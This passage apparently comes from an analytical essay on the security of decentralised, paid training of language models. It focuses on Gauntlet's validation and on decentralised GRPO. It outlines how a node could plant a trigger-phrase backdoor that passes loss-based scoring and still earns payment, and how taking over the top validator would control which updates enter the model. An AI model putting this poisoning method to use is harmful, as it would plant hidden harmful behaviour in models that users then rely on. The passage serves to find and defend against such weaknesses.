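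These runs show that paying strangers can produce a competent model, but the published tests of the scoring fall well short of testing poisoning. Lidin and colleagues simulated an ordinary node, one that trained on twice as much text, and one that had fallen three rounds behind, and the ratings clearly separated the three. They say that scaling the updates greatly reduced the effect of Byzantine nodes, but give no figures. They acknowledge that the scheme may fail to detect some malicious behaviour, and that one bad update can do damage before the node's score falls. The main text of the 2026 paper describes no test with poisoned data either.

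A backdoor could probably pass Gauntlet's validation. Gauntlet lets nodes choose additional training text and rewards them if training on it lowers the loss. A node could train on its assigned text and add some documents that pair a trigger phrase with a harmful response. The validator measures loss on random text, which almost never contains the trigger, so the score would hardly change. This is the case where q equals e, and the network would pay the attacker like any other contributor. Scaling limits each node to a fifteenth of the update, but the attacker can repeat the attack every round. The square in the payment formula wouldn't deter an attacker from running several nodes if they care more about the backdoor than the tokens.

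Attackers can also target the validator. Bittensor requires validators to stake tokens, which they can lose if they behave dishonestly. But in the 2025 implementation, only the validator with the largest stake supplied the list of top nodes and the checkpoints from which new nodes started. An attacker who took over this validator could choose whose updates entered the model.

*Hail to the Thief* (2025) tests poisoning in a related kind of open training, decentralised GRPO. GRPO improves a language model by having it write several answers to each prompt and reinforcing the ones that score best. In the decentralised version, nodes train on each other's answers, so an attacker can poison other nodes' models by sharing malicious ones. The paper proposes one defence that checks how likely the model would have been to write each answer and another that has a separate language model judge the answers.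 Together with a limit on answer length to prevent denial of service, the two defences stopped the attacks in the paper's tests. The attackers had a fixed aim and weren't competing for payment, so the tests don't show what happens when a node can earn money by passing the checks and still plant a backdoor.
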